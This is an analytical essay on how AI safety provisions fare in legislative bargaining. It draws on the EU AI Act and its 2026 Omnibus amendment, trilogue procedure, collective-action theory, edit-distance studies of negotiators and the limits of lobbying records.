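# Which AI safety provisions survive legislative bargaining and why

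## What it means for a safety provision to survive

An AI safety provision is a single duty, ban, right or power in a bill that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, such as a duty to report serious incidents or a regulator's power to inspect a model. Lawmakers rarely adopt such provisions as first drafted. Governments, legislators, companies and campaign groups bargain over the text, and some provisions remain intact while others are weakened, delayed or removed. Political scientists have studied this kind of bargaining for decades in fields such as transport and environmental regulation, but the AI record is short. It consists mainly of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a 2026 amendment to that Act, and a few laws and failed bills in US states, above all California and New York.

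The AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, delayed one set of safety duties and added a new ban. The AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, whose use can seriously damage someone's safety or rights. Those duties were to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were running late. It also banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

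### Five outcomes

A provision can have one of five outcomes, and the Omnibus has an example of each. *Kept* means that the provision keeps its legal force. A company that judges its system exempt from the high-risk category must still register it in an EU database; the Omnibus only shortened the form. *Narrowed* means that the provision stays but requires less or covers fewer people. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. It now requires them to take measures that support such understanding, and specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

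A provision is *deferred* when the law leaves its substance to a later instrument. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus removed most of the Act's direct duties and told the Commission, the EU's executive, to write matching requirements into the machinery rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. A provision is *delayed* when it is given a later start date, as the high-risk duties were. A provision is *deleted* when it is removed from the law. For example, the Commission lost its power to impose a single template for companies' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead.

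The categories overlap in some cases. The machinery rules are both deferred and late, since the delegated acts need not apply until August 2028. The distinction is still useful because the arguments that delay a clause usually differ from those that remove its content.

### Who organises and who does not

The standard account of why some clauses do badly begins with the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the argument, Olson (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his own dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. So rational, self-interested farmers don't pay. The tariff is a public good for the group, and people under-supply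 public goods when they can enjoy them without contributing.

The result depends on group size. If two identical firms share a benefit, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins, and the two can bargain over how to divide the work. The share falls to a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't, such as a job that requires union membership or insurance that comes with joining a professional association. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives.

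Suppose a rule requiring AI developers to commission outside audits would cost each of five developers €20 million a year and be worth €1 a year to each of 400 million residents. Its benefits would be four times its costs. Now suppose a €1 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign would be worth €2 million (0.1 × €20 million) to each developer, so any one of them would gain by funding it alone. Raising the rule's chance of passing by ten points would be worth ten cents to each resident. The developers have a *concentrated interest*, meaning that a few actors each have much at stake, while the residents have a *diffuse interest*, meaning that many people each have little at stake.

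The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. He tried the idea out in *Political Organizations* and, according to Contemporary Thinkers, developed it in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). DeLong (1982), *Models of Regulation*, a review of the 1980 book, lists the four combinations. Wilson calls the politics majoritarian when costs and benefits are both diffuse. When both are concentrated, the result is interest-group politics, with one organised side against another. Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs produce client politics, as with subsidies that draw little attention. Diffuse benefits and concentrated costs produce entrepreneurial politics, because somebody has to take up the cause of people who are not organised.

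Typical AI provisions fall into the table roughly as follows. The placing is a matter of judgement, and several rows could move.

| Provision | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Wilson's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of large models | A few developers | The public; also audit firms | Entrepreneurial |
| Incident reports | A few developers | The public | Entrepreneurial |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers | Staff who speak up; the public | Between interest-group and entrepreneurial |
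| Liability for harm | Developers and their insurers | Injured people and their lawyers | Entrepreneurial before the harm, interest-group after it |
| Ban on police face recognition | Police forces and interior ministries | Anyone in a public place | Entrepreneurial |
| AI literacy duty | Every company that supplies or uses AI | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian |
| Exemption for one industry | The public | That industry | Client |

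Most of what people mean by AI safety falls in the entrepreneurial rows, where the simple prediction is that rules lose. A rule can lose without being deleted. *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, a guide that uses Wilson's table to choose tactics, lists delay among the tactics for entrepreneurial politics, and a rule that starts two years late costs its targets nothing until then.

The prediction has many problems if taken without qualification. The civil rights, environmental and women's movements all organised on a large scale for interests that Olson's logic would leave unrepresented. Wilson thought it much too simple to say that regulated industries determine what regulators do. A single-explanation theory of regulation, he wrote, is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* reproduces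 his table with a similar warning that the table cannot forecast outcomes.

Critics usually point to policy entrepreneurs, crises, and firms that want the rule. A policy entrepreneur is a politician, official or campaigner who spends time and reputation on a cause whose beneficiaries will not organise, often in return for credit. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* describes Michael McNamara in that role. McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, was a rapporteur on the Omnibus, meaning he helped lead Parliament's work on the bill.

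Crises give people who had barely thought about a subject a reason to be angry about it, all at once. According to Prospect's review of *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals make it temporarily embarrassing for legislators to block a law on a company's behalf. They noticed this pattern in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial law that followed the 2008 crash, and think the crash alone would not have produced a strong law. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an introduction to an interview with the two, describes scandals as having a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States.

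Some firms gain from regulation. DeLong cites a 1981 book whose subtitle describes the US Clean Air Act as a multibillion-dollar bail-out for producers of high-sulphur coal. The benefits of clean air are spread very widely, yet part of an industry had good reason to like how Congress pursued it. An AI developer that already runs safety tests might likewise welcome a rule that makes its rivals pay for them too.

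The nudifier ban fits nearly all of these explanations, so it is poor evidence for any one of them. McNamara championed it, and there was a scandal when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, some of them minors. Opposition was also weak, because few politicians will defend a nudifier app and the ban covers makers of general image tools only if such images are a foreseeable result and they lack reasonable safeguards. The literacy duty fits less well. Its costs were spread thinly over many kinds of companies, but lawmakers still narrowed it, citing the burden on smaller firms.

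### Where the bargaining happens

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national governments, each adopt a position on it. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed three-way talks (trilogues) to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council took its position in December 2022, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Omnibus moved far faster, from a Council position on 13 March 2026 to a deal on 7 May, after nine hours of negotiation according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according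 to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Bargaining takes place inside the Commission before anyone outside sees a draft, between party groups in Parliament, between governments in the Council, and in the trilogues. It resumes after adoption, when officials and standards bodies fill in the details the law left for later.

In a US state, by contrast, a member of the legislature introduces the bill. A policy committee hears it, and a fiscal committee usually does too if it costs money. Either committee can demand amendments or let the bill die. In every state but Nebraska, the bill must then pass a second chamber, and both chambers must agree on the same text. The governor then signs or vetoes it, and legislators seldom override a veto. So the sponsor bargains twice, first with colleagues and lobbyists over amendments and later with a governor who can reject the whole bill. That second stage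 has no real counterpart in Brussels. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most capable models, passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto to intense lobbying by technology companies.

### What is different about frontier risk

A frontier-risk provision aims to prevent severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Only a few companies train such models, which is close to Olson's ideal case for organised opposition. But the small number also helps the provision, because a rule that binds only a few very large developers avoids a complaint that recurs in the Omnibus, that regulation burdens small and medium-sized firms.

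The harms are a harder problem because most have not yet happened on the scale these provisions address, so there are no victims to testify and no scandal to exploit. Wilson's table assumes that people can tell who will gain and who will pay. DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about what happens in the common case where nobody knows. The victims of a nudifier app can be identified, but the people protected by a rule on models that might one day help someone build a weapon do not know who they are.

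Technical content and fast-changing models both give legislators reason to leave detail to a later code or standard. A legislator who wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities has to say which tests, and the people who know most about the tests work for the developers. Any number written into the law may be out of date within a year or two. Deferral is therefore sensible, but it can delay the duties that depend on it. The standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties came late, and this became the official reason for postponing those duties. The Omnibus neither suspended nor postponed the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. These duties already applied, so there was perhaps less to wait for.

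### Why the first draft is a poor yardstick

Counting how many provisions of the first draft remain in the final law is an unreliable measure of survival, partly because the result depends on which text one starts from. The Omnibus kept the database duty if the starting point is the AI Act of 2024, but revived it if the starting point is the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, since the Council describes the duty as "reinstated" during the negotiations.

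Negotiators also ask for things they expect to give up. A sponsor who wants seven provisions might put ten in the bill so that she can trade three away. If the final law contains the seven she wanted, the survival rate is 70 percent, which looks like the result of industry pressure even though she lost nothing she cared about. Another sponsor might want ten provisions, hear that three are hopeless, and draft only seven. If all seven pass, the survival rate is 100 percent, and researchers are unlikely to find any record of the three she left out. Overstating survival is probably the worse error for frontier-risk provisions, if fear of a fight with a few powerful firms keeps the boldest ideas out of the draft. Interviews and leaked drafts can correct for some of this.

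A clause can also survive on paper without having any effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the authority to correct failures under the AI Act lies partly with institutions that most member states have not yet set up. Similarly, days before the nudifier ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

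## How a clause passes through a trilogue

Negotiators now work out nearly every contested EU law in trilogues, which the EU treaties do not mention. The formal procedure lets Parliament and the Council amend each other's texts over as many as three readings, but in practice their negotiators settle the text before Parliament's first reading. Between 2014 and 2019 they held 1,185 trilogues on 346 bills, an average of about 3.4 per bill. Egendal (2025), in *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, reports that every law agreed in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term passed at first reading or early in the second. The average bill in that term took 2.35 trilogues, and the AI Act took five. His thesis draws on meetings he observed and 62 interviews with people from Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

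Suppose the Commission wants AI developers to report accidents and writes this clause into a bill: "The developer of a highly capable AI model shall report every serious incident to the national authority within three days of becoming aware of it, with a description of the harm, its likely cause and the corrective measures already taken."

### From proposal to mandates

Only the Commission can propose an EU law, so its officials are the first people who can drop the reporting clause, and they can do it before anyone outside knows it existed. Once the Commission publishes the bill, the clause has an advantage because it stays in the text unless somebody changes it. Egendal watched party-group advisers in Parliament nearly return to the Commission's wording when they were stuck on an amendment. The Commission can also withdraw the whole bill until the Council has acted on it. If the Commission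 formally objects to one of Parliament's amendments, the Council can accept that amendment only unanimously.

In Parliament, a committee takes charge of the bill, and every party group other than the rapporteur's may appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow it. Members table amendments, and a committee majority can delete the reporting clause, tighten it or leave it alone. The committee's report then becomes Parliament's mandate, the position its negotiators are supposed to defend. A tenth of all members can demand that the full Parliament vote on whether to open talks. Outsiders can follow much of this because Parliament streams committee meetings and publishes the report. They cannot follow the private meetings where the rapporteur and the shadows work out compromises, which one Green member criticised in an interview for *Black boxes and open secrets* (Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood, 2021).

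In the Council, officials from the 27 governments go through the bill in working parties. The governments' ambassadors, who meet in a committee called Coreper, then approve the mandate. Outsiders can usually get the mandate but have trouble learning which governments asked for what. Council papers traditionally recorded national objections in footnotes, but Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood's interviewees said that not all working parties still do this. A parliamentary assistant told Egendal that she had to ask around the national missions in Brussels to find out whether the whole Council or only one country backed a demand.

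The Council usually settles its mandate after Parliament, so it can write the mandate knowing Parliament's position. But for the AI Act, Parliament adopted its position six months after the Council, on the same day as the first trilogue.

### The four-column document

Staff then put the texts side by side in a working table, the four-column document. The first three columns hold the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's versions, and the fourth holds the compromise as it emerges. Two lines of the table for the reporting clause might look like this:

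| Commission | Parliament | Council | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within three days | Report within two days | Report within ten days | Report within [...] days |
| (nothing) | Publish a summary of each report | (nothing) | |

Staff colour a line green once they have provisionally agreed on it, and put square brackets around anything they postpone. Nobody votes on the fourth column line by line. Parliament's requirement to publish a summary can disappear if the people filling in the column leave its cell empty and the politicians accept the result. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on leaked copies of the document.

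### What staff settle and what politicians settle

Parliament sends its rapporteur, the shadow rapporteurs and the committee chair to a political trilogue. The Council Presidency, held by one member state for six months, negotiates alone for all 27 governments. The Commission officially attends as a broker, but Egendal thinks it makes more sense to treat it as a third negotiator with its own interests.

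At the first meeting, the politicians start to sort the open points into political ones, which they will discuss themselves, and technical ones, which they leave to staff. The rest of the meeting is often little more than introductions and a photograph. One adviser in Parliament told Egendal that people underrate this meeting, because Parliament finds it much harder to make an issue political later if it did not raise the issue early.

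Technical meetings follow, and the Swedish Presidency counted about four of them for every political one. In Egendal's account, staff send a clause to politicians only if the institutions really disagree on it and it is important enough to need their attention. One adviser guessed that staff settle roughly 90 percent of points themselves. An assistant said the two sides could argue for a long time over whether a deadline should be three days or four, but he would never take that to a politician. Wide gaps over numbers and dates usually do go to politicians, so a dispute between two days and ten probably would.

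Some of the substantive bargaining happens in smaller drafting sessions between staff of the rapporteur, the Presidency and the Commission. A Commission official said that on one recent bill these sessions had produced compromises on most if not all issues, so the technical meetings were mostly a formality. He did not know whether the other party groups in Parliament were aware of the sessions. A few officials can weaken the reporting clause at this stage, and a campaigner has almost no way to find out except from one of them. Egendal found no available record even of the ordinary technical meetings.

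### Red lines, package deals and the last night

A *red line* is a point on which a negotiating team says it will not give way. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning (2019), in *In the Shadow of Public Opinion*, write that Parliament's team has only a few, generally on prominent issues that the public recognises, and is willing to give way to the Council on technical details that would be hard to explain in a public debate. Interviewees from the Council's side also told Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood that Parliament conceded technical detail, and some thought it did so because it lacked expertise and was eager to win political points. A member of Parliament complained that the Council moved issues into technical trilogues to exploit that weakness.

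Negotiators settle the last open points in a *package deal*, in which each side gives way on some points in return for others and no point is final until all are agreed. Nearly half of Egendal's interviewees (30 of 62) brought up this kind of trading. Staff try to go into the final meeting with no more than about ten open points, some of which they have left open on purpose to trade. Numbers and deadlines are useful for this because negotiators can adjust them in small steps. The traded points can be unrelated, so Parliament might accept a longer reporting deadline in return for a concession on fines.

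Negotiating teams put some demands into their mandates only to trade them away, and both the other side and outsiders have to guess which ones. A safety group may therefore spend months defending a clause that its allies in Parliament have already marked as a concession.

The final trilogue is "open-ended", meaning the parties intend to stay until they have a deal, often through the night. A Commission official remembered a negotiator for Parliament who gave up a point in the early hours because she was exhausted. Time pressure can hurt the Council as well. One ambassador pressed very hard for something, then dropped it because he had more important disputes elsewhere. Preparation seems to help. In another case, the Presidency made a final offer in the middle of the night, and Parliament's team asked for five minutes alone. The team came back with a fallback text it had written beforehand,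 and the Presidency accepted it.

Those are individual stories, and nobody has counted how often tiredness decides a point. Egendal acknowledges that he did most of his interviews near the end of a parliamentary term, when the pressure to finish was unusually high. Still, people from all three institutions described the pressure similarly. It is strongest when a Presidency or a parliamentary term is about to end, since nobody knows who will be negotiating afterwards.

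### After the handshake

When the politicians announce a deal, parts of the text may not have been written yet. One adviser said that "vast parts" of a deal were sometimes only an outline. Another described two weeks of drafting, from eight in the morning to eight at night, after the politicians had quickly struck a deal. Technical meetings on the AI Act continued in January 2024, the month after its final trilogue.

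Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague on purpose. They call this constructive ambiguity, and it lets each side interpret the wording as it prefers. If they could not agree on a number of days for a reporting clause, they might write "without undue delay" and let regulators and courts work out what it means. Lawyers from the institutions then check the drafting and oversee the translations, and they go back to the negotiators when they find a real problem. The Commission may also ask for changes that nobody considered during the overnight talks. Journalists and most campaigners have probably moved on by then, even though the exact wording can still change.

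In the last step, the member states' ambassadors (Coreper) and the parliamentary committee vote to approve the deal, then the full Parliament and the ministers vote to adopt it. These votes are public, but in practice they are on the whole package. If Parliament changed one clause, the deal would no longer hold and the bill would go to a second reading. Rejections are very rare. Egendal gives the example of the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps. In February 2024 the ambassadors failed to find a majority for the deal the Presidency had negotiated, though the EU later adopted the law.

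### How far negotiators stray from their mandates

Political scientists can compare Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the final text of a bill, since they cannot sit in on hundreds of trilogues. *How much do agents in trilogues deviate from their principals' instructions?* (Laloux and Delreux, 2018) does this for all 111 bills that trilogue negotiators settled at first reading between December 2012 and 2016 and for which both institutions had adopted a mandate. For each bill, a computer program counted the fewest word-level edits (insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves) needed to turn one text into another.

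Some movement is unavoidable, since two sides with different mandates cannot both get everything. So the researchers subtract half the distance between the two mandates, which is what each side would give up by meeting in the middle. They divide the rest by the length of the mandate to make short and long bills comparable:

deviation = (edits from own mandate to final text − ½ × edits between the two mandates) ÷ words in own mandate

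Suppose each mandate has 10,000 words and the two are 2,000 edits apart. Meeting halfway would take 1,000 edits from each side. If the final text is 4,000 edits away from Parliament's mandate, the rapporteur scores (4,000 − 1,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.30. The 222 scores averaged 0.303, and only ten were zero or below. Laloux and Delreux conclude that negotiators move further than a compromise requires.

Rapporteurs averaged 0.40 and Presidencies 0.21, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the Council can give more precise instructions because it usually writes its mandate second, and that rebelling is easier there because a blocking minority is enough. They also think shadow rapporteurs may give the rapporteur more freedom, because the rapporteur can check with them on the spot whether a concession would still win a majority. Contrary to expectation, neither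 the size of the rapporteur's group or the Presidency's country nor the breadth of support for the mandate made a significant difference.

The difference between the two institutions is more convincing than the general claim about excess movement. Suppose the mandates for the reporting clause differ only in the deadline, with Parliament wanting two days and the Council ten, and the negotiators settle on five. The mandates are one word apart, so the formula's baseline is half an edit for each side. Each side has changed one word, so both score (1 − 0.5) ÷ 40 = 0.0125. These scores count as excess movement, although five days is between two and ten. Some of the apparent excess may therefore come from negotiators writing new words.

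But the same formula applies to both institutions, so this problem cannot easily explain why rapporteurs score nearly twice as high. If the two mandates are of similar length, the gap means that final texts tend to be closer to the Council's version than to Parliament's. Laloux and Delreux checked their measure against two earlier case studies, on animal testing and on railways, which also found that Parliament's side gave up more. A safety clause that appears only in Parliament's column is probably less likely to survive than one that appears only in the Council's.

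### What word counts miss

The reporting clause has 40 words. If negotiators replace "shall" with "may", the developer no longer has to report anything, but the word-level distance is only 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025. If they instead replace "the corrective measures already taken" with "any remedial steps it took", the duty is practically the same, but five words have changed and the distance is 0.125. In a law of 40,000 words, the change that removes the duty would score 0.000025.

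Laloux and Delreux's index might not register a change from "shall" to "may" at all. They delete very common words before counting, because such words normally carry little information. If their list includes "shall" and "may", the change scores zero. They state that the index does not show how a negotiator's movement affects the content of the law.

Closed-door trilogues do not seem to change the Commission's proposals more than the formal procedure does, though earlier studies disagreed on this. In *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission’s success in legislative negotiations*, Laloux examined 1,192 bills from 1999 to 2016 using a similar measure, a score from 0 to 1 that is roughly the chance that any one word of the proposal changed. Of these bills, 19 percent needed no negotiation because Parliament and the Council already agreed. When he grouped these with the bills that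 went through the formal procedure, trilogues seemed to change proposals more, by about 0.12 on the scale. When he put them in their own category, the effect disappeared, and trilogue texts were slightly closer to the proposal (by 0.04) than those agreed at second reading. The score measures only how much text changed, so two procedures with equal scores could still differ in which duties they weaken.

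Edit distance is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of which safety provisions survive. Someone has to read each clause and record whom it binds, whether it uses "shall" or "may", what triggers it, when it is due and who can enforce it. Edit distance can first help pick out bills where negotiators moved unusually far, which is one of the uses Laloux and Delreux recommend for it.

### Who outside the room finds out

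Emilio De Capitani, a retired European Parliament official, asked for full access to two trilogue documents, and Parliament refused. In March 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal. It held that trilogues are part of the legislative process and rejected a "general presumption of non-disclosure". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already asked them in 2016 to publish more and to build a shared database of trilogue documents. That same year the institutions committed to a joint database on the progress of bills, but it still did not exist when Egendal finished his thesis in early 2025.

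A party adviser in Parliament told Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning that insiders leaked four-column documents "as a matter of routine". Their articles report 86, 87 and 100 interviews with people inside and outside the process, but these numbers should not be added up because the interviews come from one project that ran from 2017 to early 2019. In *Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making* (Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, 2021), the main dividing line is between groups that have an office in Brussels and groups that do not, and it matters less whether a group represents business or a public cause.

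Access gets worse towards the end, when talks speed up and the parties look for agreement among themselves. One business association described the trilogues as "Too many, too quick". Consultancies, whose clients are mostly businesses, reported no shortage of information. So the groups most likely to know that the reporting clause might be traded away on the last night are those that can pay a consultancy.

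Some NGOs gain access to the negotiations by being useful to negotiators. Members of Parliament and their staff ask them to press national governments for a position that Parliament wants, and governments sometimes use business groups to press Parliament. One NGO said it was "almost negotiating for the negotiator". Where interviewees saw NGOs influencing Parliament, they judged the effect strong in over half of cases, compared with 13.6 percent for business groups.

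I would not lean on that figure for AI, and there are good reasons for caution.

The study records impressions rather than outcomes. Many of the groups had answered the Ombudsman's consultation on trilogues, so they were probably more engaged than most. It also left out individual companies, including multinationals, although a few very large companies have the most at stake on frontier risk.

### Two models of Parliament, and a technical duty

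Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning describe two ways Parliament might behave once the talks start. In one, a *responsive* Parliament champions diffuse interests. It benefits from every party group being able to have someone in the room, and its negotiators can warn the Council that a concession would look bad in public. Publicity from NGOs gives that warning force.

A *responsible* Parliament behaves more like a second Council. Now that it shares the power to make law, it limits its demands to what looks workable. It also needs detailed expertise quickly, and national governments know most about implementing laws. The Council can therefore tell Parliament that its amendments are unrealistic, and NGOs that keep making the issue more contentious become awkward allies. Both models are deliberate simplifications, and there is some evidence for each.

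The two models would apply to different parts of a duty to let independent experts test an AI model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The general idea is easy to explain, and a rapporteur could make it a red line, as the responsive model predicts. But the duty depends on details that the law has to settle, including which version of the AI model the testers get, how long they have, who pays them and whether the developer can stop them from publishing. Hardly any voters will hear about these details. Staff would probably handle most of them under time pressure, with the Council asking whether each one is practical, which is the setting the responsible model describes. The most likely result is a testing duty that Parliament can announce as a win, with weaker terms than its mandate asked for. No study has checked this prediction on a set of AI clauses.

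Parliament's negotiators sometimes have more expertise than the Council's, though. An official from a smaller member state told Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood that his government had faced a parliamentary team with better technical knowledge than its own. He also said that his country lacked expertise in some areas, including IT, and that this made it an attractive target for lobbyists. Negotiators sometimes need an expert answer overnight, and an NGO with engineers on its staff could supply one if it knew the question had come up.

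## What lobbying records show and what they cannot show

People who were not in a trilogue can try to work out who pressed for what from public registers of lobbying organisations, lists of meetings, and the letters and draft amendments that officials release on request. These records are fairly good evidence of who had money and who got a meeting, but much weaker evidence of what anyone asked for. They hardly ever show why a clause changed.

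### The European records

The EU Transparency Register is a joint database of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Organisations that lobby them enter their aims, fields of interest and, if commercial, a yearly lobbying budget. Registration is voluntary, but Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists. In *Who really has the EU's ear*, Kergueno (2026), who works for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, counted 17,269 entries, 47 percent of them companies and business associations and 27 percent NGOs.

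Companies declare their lobbying budgets in the register in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999, and analysts usually add up the lower ends. Registrants don't have to break down their budgets by the law they lobbied on, so Meta's €10 million a year covers privacy and competition rules as well as AI. Since September 2021, NGOs and other non-commercial bodies have declared their whole budget instead of a lobbying budget, so nobody can use the register to compare what the two sides of an argument spent.

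Many entries are also wrong. Register staff checked 4,559 of them in 2019 and found only 53.6 percent satisfactory, according to Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Pockets, Open Doors*. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained about suspicious budgets, and corrections worth €47.7 million followed. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), only €2.45 million of this was spending that firms had left out, and the other €45.3 million came from entries that shrank or disappeared. This is surprising because campaigners mostly worry about hidden budgets, but the complaint grew out of a ranking of the largest declared budgets, where exaggeration is easier to spot than concealment.

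Counts of lobbying meetings from different years are hard to compare because the disclosure rules have changed so much. Until December 2024, only commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The duty then spread to some 1,100 more managers. *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025) reports that the Commission published 5,813 meetings in the first four months, against 2,183 over a similar period of the previous mandate. Most of that increase probably reflects wider disclosure rather than more lobbying. Kergueno's platform also counts each organisation separately, so one meeting with five trade associations appears as five.

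Members of Parliament and their assistants must publish their meetings with lobbyists too, though they may still meet unregistered ones. Only slightly more than half of members log visitors under their official register names, so analysts cannot reliably link Parliament's meetings to lobbying budgets. When negotiators settled the AI Act in 2023, the narrower rules still applied, so the Commission staff who handled most points in technical meetings did not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

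Documents that officials release on request can be far more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory used one such request to obtain 134 pages of detailed changes to the AI Act that Meta had sent to EU governments. But what governments release depends on who asks and which government answers. Vidal (2025) and a colleague spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their AI meetings with large technology companies. Spain treated minutes as internal notes. Denmark confirmed that meetings had taken place but said nobody had taken minutes. Some documents arrived with all but a couple of words blacked out. Spain and Denmark both sit in the Council, whose version of a bill tends to be closer to the final law, so records are thin for the institution where they might matter most.

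### The American records

US federal law requires lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists, to report their lobbying every quarter. They list the issues and bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a rounded total of what they earned or spent. They do not have to name the members of Congress they met or say whether they supported or opposed a bill.

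Analysts usually count "AI lobbying clients" by searching lobbying reports for AI bills and phrases. A hospital chain that mentions AI once counts as one client, the same as OpenAI. Spending is harder to measure. If a company reports $2 million for a quarter and lists AI beside tax and cloud contracts, an analyst can either count the whole $2 million as AI lobbying or guess a share. Any total for AI lobbying spending depends heavily on that choice.

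California and New York filings link lobbying more closely to individual bills. Employers of lobbyists in California report quarterly and list the bills they lobbied on, but do not report how much they spent on each. Legislative committees there also publish lists of the organisations that formally support or oppose a bill, so a company's public position is usually easy to find. New York lobbyists report every two months and name the bills and the offices or officials they approached. Both states count attempts to influence whether the governor signs a bill as lobbying. The filings can show that a company lobbied on a bill the governor later vetoed, but not what it asked the governor to do.

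### The headline figures

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl produce most of the figures that journalists quote about lobbying in Brussels, by adding up the budgets that digital companies and their associations declare in the register. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports that the total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, according to Euronews (2025). AI was the most lobbied subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

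LobbyControl's newest figure, from May 2026, is €73 million, which covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. Their combined budgets have risen by 57.8 percent since 2020. The number of technology lobbyists in this top group has not grown, so the rise comes from larger individual budgets rather than new entrants. The €73 million does not show a fall from the €151 million total, which covers a wider group. Newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral account for part of the increase in that wider total.

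Neither total is a sum for AI, let alone for the AI Act.

The most cited figures on meetings come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported during the negotiations that industry accounted for 66 percent of the AI Act meetings that members of Parliament held with lobbyists in 2023, and 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials. A few months later, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the Commission figure for 2023 at 78 percent. The difference is a reason for caution about percentages based on a few dozen or a few hundred meetings, which can change by several points as late entries arrive.

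Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their choices, such as which firms count as digital industry, deserve a close look. Their numbers are still usable because the registers are public and others can repeat the sums. It is harder to say what share would be fair. Companies and business associations make up 47 percent of the register, so 78 percent is well above their share of registrants. But most of the AI Act's duties fall on companies, and officials have good reasons to ask them how a duty would work.

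Adding up corporate meetings also treats business as one side. *Choosing lobbying sides*, a study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), found that firms in finance and retail had particular reasons to lobby against it, but that a larger and more varied group of firms outmatched them.

### From access to influence

Kergueno, who has spent years publishing meeting data, cautions that "access does not equal legislative impact". Spending is not a reliable measure of impact either. A company has more reason to lobby when lawmakers threaten it with a strict rule, so it can spend heavily and still lose. Digital lobbying budgets rose in the years when the EU adopted the AI Act, and rose again before the Commission proposed to loosen it. Corporate Europe Observatory itself attributed the late weakening of the Act's rules on general-purpose models to two start-ups with friends in the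 French and German governments, not to the biggest spenders.

Political scientists have tried to get past access by measuring *preference attainment*, which is how close a law ends up to what a group wanted. They place every position on an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare two distances:

score = |group's ideal − status quo| − |group's ideal − outcome|

The status quo here means the law as it would stand if the bill failed. The score is positive if the law moved towards the group's position and negative if it moved away.

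*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) uses tyre noise as an example. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits, so their position and the status quo are both 0 on the scale. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, and their position is 100. The final law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, which an official placed at 75. A group's score is the distance from its position to the status quo minus the distance from its position to the final law. The environmental groups therefore score 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers score 0 − 75 = −75.

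In an invented bill on outside testing of AI models, 0 is no duty, 100 is a test of every model before release, and the law ends up at 40. A safety group that wanted 100 scores 100 − 60 = 40, and a developer that wanted 0 scores −40. A university department that thought 40 was about right, and whose only lobbying was one email that nobody opened, scores 40 − 0 = 40. That equals the score of the safety group, which campaigned for two years, because the measure does not separate luck from influence.

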